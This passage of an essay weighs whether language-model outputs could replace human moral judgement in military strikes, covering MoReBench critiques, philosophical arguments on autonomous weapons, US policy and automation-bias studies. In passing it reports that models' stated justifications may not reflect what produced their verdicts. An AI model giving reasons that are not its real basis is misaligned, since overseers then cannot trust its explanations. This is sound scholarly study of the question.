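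Zhu and Lazar think the test underestimated the models, because the experts had written marking schemes listing everything a good answer should consider, whereas the models had written answers. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6's schemes covered 89 per cent of the content of the experts' schemes, while its ordinary answers scored 71 per cent. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 88 and 68 per cent.

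Zhu and Lazar also objected to the experts' criteria. MoReBench's instructions required each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include, but by their count 44 per cent were too narrow. A criterion for the strike case might require an answer to mention the chance of the launcher moving before dusk, when a good answer need only consider whether waiting would save lives. After GPT-5.4 rewrote the narrow criteria and another model checked the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89.

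The results differ partly because the two tasks test different things. MoReBench's original method measures which considerations a model brings up, and how it handles them, when deciding what to do. Zhu and Lazar's first method measures which considerations it can list when asked for everything that might matter. A medical student may be able to list every cause of chest pain in an exam and still miss one when examining a patient. The original task is closer to what a machine will have to do if it is used to make decisions.

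Even so, a low score on that task need not mean poor reasoning, because a good argument for one course of action leaves a lot out. Zhu and Lazar complain that nobody can interpret a score of 60 or 70 without a human score on the same task. The experts' essays provide a rough one. They averaged 53 and 55, while the models' answers scored between 63 and 75 when Zhu and Lazar marked them against the original criteria. This undercuts the claim that the models' scores were poor, but it hardly shows that the models reason better than philosophers, because the essays were only about 500 words long and argued for conclusions the experts had not chosen.

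The more favourable results also have problems. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a small and dated model, produced marking schemes that covered 81 per cent of the experts' content, although its answers scored only 54. If a model that weak comes close to the best ones, writing a marking scheme may require little more than knowing what people usually mention in moral discussions. Making a criterion more general also makes it easier to meet, even if the original was well written. After the criteria were rewritten in more general terms, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89 and GPT-5.4 scored 90. The rewriting may have removed some of the attention to particular circumstances that Haas and colleagues want to test.

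Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' schemes contained more than twice as many unique points as the experts'. Most of the extra points concerned balanced framing, practical steps and the like, and Zhu and Lazar concede that some may not count as moral considerations. The models and the experts had about the same number of points on consequences.

Their results make it hard to maintain that current models lack moral knowledge but, as Zhu and Lazar say, do not show that this knowledge produces the verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers they examined checked whether a model's stated justification was the actual basis for its verdict. Lazar notes that current models can easily produce a justification for either side of a question. For many commercial models, MoReBench scored a generated summary of the reasoning rather than the original.

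We can test a justification by seeing whether it holds in other cases. If a model recommends holding fire because the three civilians are medics, it should give medics similar weight in the next brief. Lazar's group tried something like this with sets of seven statements, each describing more of the same good or bad thing than the last, and compared every statement with a fixed alternative. As the statements in a set became more attractive, a coherent model should have chosen them more often. The best models did this 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and did worse on subjects further from their safety training. The inconsistent rankings that Wasson and colleagues found are a related failure. Both results suggest that sound verdicts in familiar cases are weak grounds for trusting a model in unfamiliar ones.

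### People who cannot explain their verdicts

People also give reasons that are not their real ones. A commander may sincerely claim to have held fire to spare civilians, when the real reason was dislike of the officer who proposed the strike. If armies let such people decide, it seems unfair to reject a machine because its explanations may be unreliable.

This is a good objection to judging machines by how well they explain themselves, as MoReBench partly does. It has less force against the tests that Haas and colleagues propose, because moral competence depends on what produces a verdict, not on whether the decider can describe it. A commander who explains decisions badly may still reliably hold fire when the number of civilians rises and ignore who wrote the brief, while a machine that explains itself well may do neither. Researchers can test both by changing these facts and comparing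 the decisions.

Lazar answers the complaint about double standards by pointing out that people have support in staying consistent. Institutions hold them to account, and other people object when they act inconsistently. For example, a commander who tells an inquiry that medics must be spared will find it hard to justify bombing medics the following week. Lazar's group is exploring whether AI systems could have equivalent support. Until they do, inconsistency in a machine may matter more than the same inconsistency in a person.

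A fair test would require a machine's verdicts to follow the relevant facts at least as closely as those of the people it would replace, but not perfectly. People's moral choices are also sensitive to wording, so a test that no machine could pass might disqualify most commanders as well. Kilov and colleagues came closer to this comparison than most by asking people and models the same questions, but they compared written answers and not how verdicts changed with the facts.

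Some philosophers reserve moral competence for agents capable of responsibility and concern for others. Comparing human and machine verdicts as the facts in a brief change cannot test for either, so passing such a comparison would not convince them that a machine is morally competent.

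## The case that human moral commitment cannot be replaced by outputs

Some philosophers would object to letting a machine decide who dies even if, given the same facts, it always reached the same verdict as a conscientious commander. They think a decision to kill requires something of whoever makes it, such as concern for the people who would die or readiness to answer for their deaths, and that a correct output doesn't supply it.

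Most of their arguments concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. These weapons are a case of substitution because no person judges the individual strike. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that a principled objection to these weapons must hold even if they would win a just war with the fewest possible casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and one's own troops. Complaints about poor target recognition don't meet this standard, since better engineering could fix that problem.

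### Whether anyone can write moral judgement down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two objections that are meant to meet it. Danaher (2015), in *Should We Stop Killer Robots*, sets out the first roughly like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
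2. People cannot do that.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has respectable support. John McDowell wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong. Suppose an army permits a strike on a rocket launcher if no more than five civilians are likely to die. In one brief the civilians are medics, so the army's lawyers add an exception. In the next, a medic is directing the launcher's fire, so they have to qualify the exception. McDowell would expect such cases to keep arising, and whoever notices each new problem is using a judgement that the rules do not contain. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement relies on general principles at all. Purves and colleagues also cite John Stuart Mill, who believed in a supreme moral principle but accepted that practical rules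 always have exceptions.

The first premise is weaker. It fits a program whose designers write out its instructions, like the "ethical governor" that Arkin proposed for keeping weapons within the laws of war. Danaher points out that a machine learning system instead infers its own patterns from a large set of sample cases. A language model gave advice that people preferred to a columnist's, although nobody had first written a complete moral code.

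McDowell was talking about rules that people could state and apply, and nobody can read a moral code off the billions of numbers in a trained model. One could reply that those numbers, and the arithmetic that combines them, are a set of instructions and so count as a code. But then a complete physical description of the commander's brain might count as one too.

Purves and colleagues admit that they may be wrong about morality or about machines, but say that if they are right, their claims "hold in every possible world where there are minds and morality". Danaher finds the claims plausible but too uncertain to justify a ban. The claims also matter less if a machine's verdicts always match a good commander's. The argument gives much more reason to doubt that anyone will build such a machine than to reject one that exists.

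### Acting for the right reasons

The second objection grants that a machine might decide as well as a person:

1. Whoever decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
4. Therefore they cannot kill for the right reasons, even if they kill only legitimate targets.

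The first premise comes from just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight wars. Augustine and Aquinas both cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as his conduct. Purves and colleagues also give the example of a racist soldier who goes to war because he hates the enemy's race, but who obeys every rule and kills only people whom a decent soldier would have killed. In another example, a sociopathic soldier also kills only legitimate targets, though moral reasons have no hold on him. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such men on purpose. Purves and colleagues accept that armies can't screen out every sociopath, but they think a policy of deploying sociopaths in large numbers would be much worse, and that deploying machines would resemble such a policy.

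The racist is a poor comparison because he acts for a bad reason, whereas the machine acts for no reason at all. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom helped to write the original paper, later conceded that the objection "cuts both ways". If most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives is an argument for replacing them with machines. Young (2022) argues in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is preferable even to soldiers who are likely, but not certain, to act for the right one. Young thinks only ideal soldiers would be better, and that machines might be preferable even to them if the machines saved more lives.

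Real soldiers fall short of the ideal. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites a US Army medical survey from the Iraq War and calls the number of war crimes that soldiers admitted to or had seen "staggering".

The sociopath is closer to the machine because he lacks the right reasons but doesn't have wrong ones. But people may be uneasy about him because they expect him to behave badly as soon as nobody is watching. If we assume he never will, it is less clear how much unease remains.

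Danaher imagines a human soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and hits the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine that has no moral judgement but hits the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. In a thousand attacks, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. Anyone who prefers the soldier must tell the people at the additional 150 targets that the soldier's good reasons justified the mistakes.

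Purves and colleagues say their objection gives a strong reason against using autonomous weapons in place of soldiers, but that a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it. They consider a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. Their objection applies to this mine, because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which doesn't choose at all. They still think the discriminating mine would be an improvement in one important respect, because it would spare civilians.

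The example also contains their answer to people who point out that missiles and mines have no motives either. They think the lack of a reason matters when the weapon makes the choice. The distinction is coherent, but it makes the objection modest. They do not say how many extra deaths acting for the right reason would justify, and without some idea of that number, a commander who accepts the argument still doesn't know whether to use the machine.

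### Calculation and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith thought that machines lacked something more basic than good motives. His book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of intelligence, reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is the calculation that computers are good at. It operates on representations, such as the figure 3 next to "expected civilian deaths", with no commitment to whether the world is as the figure represents it. Smith defined judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". By "dispassionate" he meant fair and open-minded, not indifferent, because a system capable of judgement must be able to tell a thing from its representation and care about the difference.

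Smith was writing about intelligence in general, but his view yields an argument about the strike:

1. Deciding whether three people may die requires judgement.
2. Judgement requires commitment to the world and to what is at stake in it.
3. Nothing is at stake for existing machines, and nothing matters to them.
4. Therefore a machine's output cannot take the place of the decision, even when it is correct.

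A commander who cares about the people in the town treats the figure in the brief as a claim about them. If a photograph shows a crowded bus next to the launcher, the commander calls the staff officer and asks where the figure of three came from. Engineers could train a machine to send the same query, and a machine that matched the commander perfectly would send it. Smith would reply that the machine still has no stake in the answer. He wrote that most computer systems "don't give a damn," even though they represent the world in ways that matter to us.

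Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and a friend of Smith's, thinks this is still true. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Mitchell (2026) credits AI with winning gold medals in mathematics competitions and predicting protein structures, but classes both as reckoning. Chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires, she says, but have no self for which anything is at stake. She presents this as her own view, and it would be difficult to test, because if any success can be classed as reckoning, none can be evidence against Smith.

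Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, is suspicious of this kind of argument. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet held that calculation was the foundation of all intellectual operations, including judgement. Once machines could calculate, people began to dismiss calculation as mindless, and definitions of intelligence have kept shifting towards whatever machines can't yet do.

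Pamuk's main objection is that Smith's ideal of judgement is too high to settle where anyone should use AI. Smith admitted that people often fall short of it. A commander who signs the order at the end of a long shift, without picturing anyone in the town, is not exercising judgement in his sense. So people's capacity for judgement is a weak reason to keep them in charge. Pamuk asks how often they use it well, what happens when they don't, and whether the results are worse than if a machine made the same decisions. She writes that we may not need AI to be committed to our survival if its reckoning is good enough at securing it. She admits that weighing costs and benefits like this may show that she already thinks like an algorithm, which was one of Smith's fears.

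She also finds no criterion in Smith's book for telling which tasks need judgement, though he was terrified that people would use reckoning systems for them. Much human work looks like reckoning, and more of it does once machines do it well. Which tasks someone thinks need judgement may also depend on their ethics. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, could regard the strike as a hard calculation and see no reason why the calculator should care. Pamuk suggests that a political idea of judgement, which goes back to Aristotle and Hannah Arendt, might help to distinguish these tasks. On this idea, people develop judgement by dealing with fellow citizens and imagining their perspectives.

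Her reply seems right about most uses of AI. If a program allocates kidneys better than a committee does, patients have little reason to mind that it doesn't care about them. Her reply is weaker when the decision is about killing, because someone could hold that we owe the three civilians a decision by a person who cares whether they live, even if a program would make fewer errors. But Smith's theory is about what judgement is, and it doesn't explain why we would owe judgement to anyone.

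### Who answers for the dead

Robert Sparrow has tried to explain what we owe to people killed in war. In Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine made no mistake about the facts. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge here. His argument runs as follows:

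1. An army may fight only by means that allow someone to be justly held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Nobody can justly hold the programmer or the commander responsible for what a truly autonomous machine chooses to do.
3. Nobody can justly hold the machine responsible either.
4. No other candidate is available.
5. Therefore armies may not use such machines.

Sparrow regards the first premise as a minimum of respect, because if nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin". He thinks the relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and the reasons for the killing. He applies the premise to existing weapons too, and argues that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who steps on them. The reply that armies already use mines therefore does little to weaken his argument.

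Purves and Jenkins once objected that if a machine never made a mistake, it would be odd to worry about whom to blame for its mistakes. This objection overlooks that the premise covers every death, including those that involve no mistake. The mother of a civilian killed in a lawful strike may also want to know who decided that destroying the launcher was worth her child's death.

The second premise is more doubtful. Sparrow has in mind a future machine that learns from experience and acts on something like its own beliefs and values, so nobody can predict what it will do. He agrees that a missile that only steers itself to its target raises no new problem. The language model that prints "strike" is between the two. The commander can't predict every answer the model will give, but knew that when connecting it to the launcher.

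Several philosophers think that somebody can always answer for the machine. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. As Skerker and colleagues describe his view, the machine makes no real decisions and only carries out conditional orders that people programmed into it, so its designers are responsible. Skerker and colleagues object that enemy soldiers would then be permitted to shoot a retired engineer for work done 30 years earlier. That doesn't seem to follow, because a person can be answerable for a weapon without being someone the enemy may kill. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept the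 just war framework but deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, attributes any accountability gap to an institution's choice or negligence. US Navy regulations hold a captain responsible for the ship even when the captain is asleep. After a negligent collision, the Navy can relieve the captain for failing to build a crew that could act responsibly unsupervised. Armies can apply the same principle to commanders who use AI. Weapons never had intentions, in Filler's view, so the intention behind a killing belongs to whoever authorised it. Machines may make it easier to hold people to account because they can record the information a commander had and the options the commander rejected, but these records are only evidence, and someone still has to answer for what they show.

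This shows that an institution can always name someone to blame, but it does not quite meet Sparrow's demand that the person deserve it. Relieving a captain of command is much milder than convicting someone of a war crime, and a court would ask what the accused could have foreseen. Filler partly answers this by prohibiting systems whose behaviour a commander cannot reliably understand in the setting where they will operate. A commander who uses one anyway deserves blame for that choice. The same requirement might exclude a language model whose verdict changes when someone retells the case from another point of view.

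Filler is more worried that leaders will use outputs as moral cover. One team collects the data, another maintains the classifier, an officer reads the confidence score and a commander approves the recommendation. Each can feel like a technician, and the commander can experience the killing as "technically authorized rather than personally owned". Filler calls this a "moral car wash". Automation bias is a different problem, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A leader can use even a correct recommendation as moral cover. Even if the strike on the launcher was justified, three people are dead, and Filler thinks the commander should feel the weight of that. Guilt and hesitation restrain violence, and a commander who has lost them may find the next strike too easy.

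Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, argues that people who deploy autonomous weapons may still feel morally implicated in what the weapons do, as a Marine company commander feels the burden of what individual Marines do out of sight. Soldiers could then suffer lasting moral distress over killings they did not choose. Alexander presents this as a theoretical possibility, without data on operators of such weapons.

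Filler does not want armies to reject AI. A commander who refuses a more discriminating system to keep clean hands, and so kills civilians it would have spared, has dirty hands too. Filler would let a commander set the permitted targets and limits in advance, leave the operation to the machine and remain responsible for the result. This is the best version of the reply that moral commitment can lie with the people who authorise a system.

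It fits awkwardly with Filler's argument, in the same chapter, that nobody can fully encode proportionality (the requirement that harm to civilians not be excessive in relation to the military advantage). A human must weigh values that have no common measure, such as the military value of a target and the cultural meaning of a damaged shrine. But a commander who only sets limits in advance, like a government that fixes an acceptable number of civilian deaths, never weighs this launcher against these three people. Either the commander's earlier decision was enough, and substitution within limits is acceptable, or proportionality needs a human judgement on each case, and the machine has to wait for one.

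### Respect for the people a machine kills

Even if someone is accountable for the deaths, the method of killing might be wrong. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), draws on Thomas Nagel's view that when we intentionally do something to people, even in war, we must treat them as people and not just as parts of a situation. On this view, a soldier who fires at an enemy acknowledges what makes that person a legitimate target. Sparrow suggests that this relationship between people is missing when a machine selects the target, because in some sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

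Sparrow then raises an objection to his own argument. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates rarely knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If an officer can use those weapons and still respect the people they kill, the same may be true of an officer who launches a robot. So he makes a more modest claim, that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, but it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, and concludes that sending one also expresses contempt. He admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons "much weaker than critics might prefer", though he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

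The retreat matters more than he acknowledges. If the wrong depends on what people find contemptuous, it would disappear once they got used to the machines. Such an argument can support a ban now, but it can't show that a machine's output could never replace a human decision.

In a reply also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), Jenkins and Purves argue that Sparrow has found no real difference between autonomous weapons and the weapons armies already accept. They add that if sending soldiers would be permissible and sending machines would kill fewer civilians, sending the machines is consistent with respect. Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. Skerker and colleagues are not persuaded, because the usual examples, such as poison gas and napalm, cause needless suffering, while a missile causes no more suffering when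 a robot fires it than when a pilot does.

The people in the town may care far more about surviving than about who decides. Sparrow discusses a report that civilians in the tribal areas of Pakistan preferred drone strikes on militants to the Pakistani army's much more destructive operations. Those drones had human pilots, but someone could cite the same kind of preference to defend autonomous ones. Sparrow answers that a choice between two threats, made by people who did nothing to cause the war, is close to coerced and justifies little. He is right that their preference doesn't justify attacking them, but if an attack is going ahead, it is still good evidence about which method treats them better.

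Sparrow also rejects the comparison with average soldiers. An army can't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten enemy fighters by pointing out that others kill three. He argues that soldiers could always have obeyed the rules, so we may expect perfection from them even if they seldom achieve it. That seems a fair standard for blaming a soldier, but it is less clearly the right one for choosing between a soldier and a machine when neither will be perfect.

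Skerker and colleagues try to rescue the idea of disrespect without relying on public opinion or good motives. They begin with why a soldier who kills an enemy under the rules of war doesn't wrong him. Their answer is an implied agreement. By enlisting, soldiers on each side give up their right not to be targeted by the other side, and they gain the same permission in return. The argument then goes:

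1. Soldiers give up this right only to agents who can bear duties.
2. Bearing duties requires an appreciation of the value of human life.
3. A machine lacks this appreciation, because it has no life or projects of its own to value.
4. Therefore soldiers have not given up the right to machines, and a commander who sends one wrongs the soldiers it kills.

The commander cannot simply pass the permission on. If you let an accountant see your financial papers, you have not agreed to the accountant sending them to another firm.

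This avoids the problem of bad motives, because a soldier needs only the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not he uses it. It also distinguishes the machine from a cruise missile, because an officer chooses the missile's target and can grasp what it means to kill the people there. Skerker and colleagues extend the argument to civilians, who accept the risk of accidental death only from people who weigh that risk with proper reluctance. They say that if a machine and a person both judged three civilian deaths acceptable and carried out the same attack, they would still have performed different actions.

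The agreement is the weak point of the argument. Skerker and colleagues set out to explain a common intuition, not to persuade the many philosophers who deny that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill. They also justify the agreement partly by its benefits to soldiers, such as protection from needless suffering. If a machine were more likely than a frightened nineteen-year-old to notice that a wounded soldier had stopped fighting, soldiers on both sides would have a good reason to extend the permission to kill to machines. Anyone who rejects this has to argue that soldiers could not give machines that permission even if they wanted to, which is harder to defend when the permission is supposed to benefit soldiers.

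### If machines come to respond to reasons

A future machine might respond to reasons only in the sense that its verdicts depended on the considerations that make them right. The claim that nobody can codify morality would then be irrelevant. The objection about acting for the right reasons would still apply, since Purves and colleagues also require mental states, but accuracy could still outweigh it. Smith's argument and the argument from the soldiers' agreement would also still apply, because the machine would still have nothing at stake.

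Sparrow's argument about responsibility might even become stronger, because the more a machine acts on its own reasons, the harder it is to blame the commander, yet the machine may still be too unlike a person for blame to mean anything. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this last claim, suggesting that military robots should be able to respond properly to blame and that it might be appropriate to punish a robot that could.

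These arguments would not apply to a conscious machine with plans of its own and a fear of death, because it would replace the commander's moral commitment with its own rather than with mere outputs. Skerker and colleagues find it hard to believe that a weapon could be like this. If one were, it could act for the right reasons, care about the people in the town and perhaps answer for killing them. Smith never claimed that only humans could have judgement, and there would be no responsibility gap if the machine were a full moral agent.

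*A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) argues that machines without consciousness may lack capacities that moral decisions need, such as empathy, while conscious machines may have moral standing themselves. An army would then have to ask whether it may build conscious machines and order them to fight. The first problem is mainly about reliability, so it matters less if the machine's verdicts are always right. The second becomes more serious as the machine becomes more like a human commander.

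Filler's warning about moral cover applies to all of these machines, because it concerns the people who use them. Leaders have long excused themselves by pointing to staff advice or proper procedure. A machine that gave excellent reasons would provide the commander with a better excuse than a confidence score does, and the commander could approve the strike without thinking about the three civilians.

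## The case for machine prediction with human judgement

The brief on the rocket launcher contains two forecasts, an 80 per cent chance of destroying it and three civilian deaths. Neither forecast determines how many deaths destroying the launcher is worth. Goldfarb, an economist, and Lindsay, who studies international security, divide decisions into prediction and judgement. Prediction is using data to fill in missing information, which they think is what AI does. Judgement is deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Their idea of judgement requires less of a commander than Smith's, since someone can decide what a launcher is worth without caring much about the people next to it.

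The claim that AI makes people more important in war rests on an economic argument. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) distinguishes substitutes, which take over a job, from complements, which become more valuable when something else gets cheaper. When bread gets cheaper, for example, people buy more butter and jam. Similarly, cheaper prediction raises the value of good data and of a clear idea of what the prediction is for.

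In the strike case, the forecasts imply that a thousand similar strikes would destroy 800 launchers and kill 3,000 civilians, or 3.75 civilians per launcher. A better model might find an hour of the day when only one civilian was likely to be nearby, which would cut the ratio to 1.25. However accurate the forecasts became, the commander would still have to judge whether either ratio was too high. If the brief gave a range of zero to twenty deaths, the commander could avoid that judgement by holding fire for lack of information. Once the model narrowed the estimate to three, the commander would have to decide whether three deaths were acceptable.

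Even if judgement becomes more valuable, armies may not supply more of it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces find targets. Twenty people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq War. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A commander who receives a hundred briefs in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each.

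Good data may also be scarce. Lindsay points out that commercial AI has plenty of data and many chances to learn from mistakes, whereas wars are rare and confusing. If the model forecasts three deaths because nobody knew that thirty people were sheltering in a cellar, a commander with good values will still make a terrible decision.

### The American rule on human judgement

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, usually known as Directive 3000.09, has governed American autonomous weapons since 2012. Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official and later a co-author of the West Point study, called the directive's 2023 revision "not a major policy change". The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon,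 and it doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons. It would presumably cover a language model wired to a missile launcher, but probably not one that only displays "strike" on the commander's screen.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the 2023 policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue it and called for annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The memorandum also places accountability for AI use in the military chain of command, not with outside regulators, as Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

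The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of policy. They can already run without a human operator, so a policy change could remove the operator without any new engineering.

Congress has considered putting the rule into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft tries to make the phrase more precise by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision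 to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The directive requires weapons to *allow* people to exercise judgement, whereas the draft would require the department to "ensure" that they do, a change that could matter a good deal. The technical conditions don't ensure this by themselves, because an operator who can stop a strike may never seriously consider stopping it. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

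### When the machine recommends an action

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before the release of ChatGPT and had forecasting systems in mind. A language model can also recommend an action, as models do in simulated international crises. The output "strike" already implies that destroying the launcher is worth three lives. The people who trained the model and wrote its prompt influenced that trade-off, perhaps without meaning to. In Chupilkin's experiment, adding one sentence changed the decision rule.

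Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that such systems hide political and ethical choices from the commander. Nobody can be held accountable for a choice if it is impossible to see who made it. They also think that officers acquire judgement by exercising it, so a generation that mostly approves recommendations may never develop it. This is a serious problem for Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that machine prediction makes human judgement more valuable, because relying on prediction would then leave fewer officers with that judgement.

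The US government has a similar worry. Two provisions of the White House memorandum would make no sense if AI supplied only neutral predictions. One prohibits national security agencies from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias". The other requires them to make sure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

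An army could try to restore the division of labour by letting the model give forecasts but no recommendations. The commander would then see "80 per cent" and "three deaths" and have to decide what to do. This would help, but a forecast of civilian deaths also depends on value judgements. Someone has to decide whether a teenager carrying ammunition counts as a civilian, and how sure the system must be that a shape in a video is a person before counting it. A commander who sees only the number three doesn't know how those questions were settled. Goldfarb and Lindsay can accept this if people make those choices knowingly, but some of the judgement then happens long before the commander reads the brief.

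### Moral decisions made in advance

When a guided torpedo hits a ship, it carries out a moral decision that people made when they launched it. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, use this example to show that people can make a moral decision well before a machine carries it out. Their other examples are less clear. A naval mine may explode when it detects a particular type of ship by its sound, and an unmanned boat may attack whatever it classifies as a threat. The people who release the boat may have little idea what it will attack. Van Diggelen and colleagues want humans to make all the moral decisions, but they concede there is no sharp boundary between making a decision and carrying it out.

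Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a trade-off between controlling a system beforehand and controlling it at the time. A commander who sets the limits for a strike the night before can think carefully and consult a lawyer, but doesn't know that a school bus will break down beside the launcher. If the commander decides on the spot instead, he or she may know about the bus but have only a minute to think. The researchers recommend settling as much as possible in advance while keeping the ability to make late changes. They also warn against handing someone a decision without enough time or information, because that person then becomes a scapegoat for faults in the system's design.

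Israel's use of Lavender, a program that searches databases for suspected combatants, may be a real example of a decision made in advance. Kahn and colleagues doubt early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. In their account, the way Israel used the program reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted under the rules of engagement. If so, commanders made much of the moral decision when they chose that level, since a lower level would have produced more targets and more mistakes.

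A decision made in advance can fail if the assumptions behind it are wrong. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated defence against ballistic missiles. Lindsay recounts that Parnas objected because the software would need assumptions about enemy weapons, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. Programmers could fix other military software in the field, and the US Navy even flew them to ships by helicopter, but they would have no chance to do this in a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes. A rule about rocket launchers has a similar weakness, because an enemy who learns of it can park launchers next to schools.

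### Whether judgement survives the machine's answer

If commanders decide case by case, the next difficulty is automation bias. It might lead a commander who sees "strike" on the screen to approve the attack even though the video shows a crowd around the launcher.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, using a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, while those with the least tended to distrust it and those with the most were better calibrated. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

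Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds, with parts of each image obscured. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. In some rounds participants received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

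It made little difference whether the advice came from an AI or a person. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, compared with 12.1 and 11.1 per cent for the public. Cadets responded more to the adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, with no explanation. The differences between the groups are therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves.)

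The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. They estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, accuracy in the practice rounds, and attitudes to and experience of AI. The paper's lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

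Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better results, though they admit they can't prove it. The cadets were all American, whereas the public sample came from nine countries, and the adjustment didn't account for this difference. The cadets also took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar. They seem to have been more sceptical of AI too, since more of them disagreed than agreed that it was more accurate than people, while the public leaned towards agreeing.

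The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure seems to include people who kept their answer because it already matched the AI's recommendation. Only about half of the recommendations were correct, and cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right without help, so they can hardly have disagreed with correct advice that often. Even so, rejecting correct advice from a machine can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

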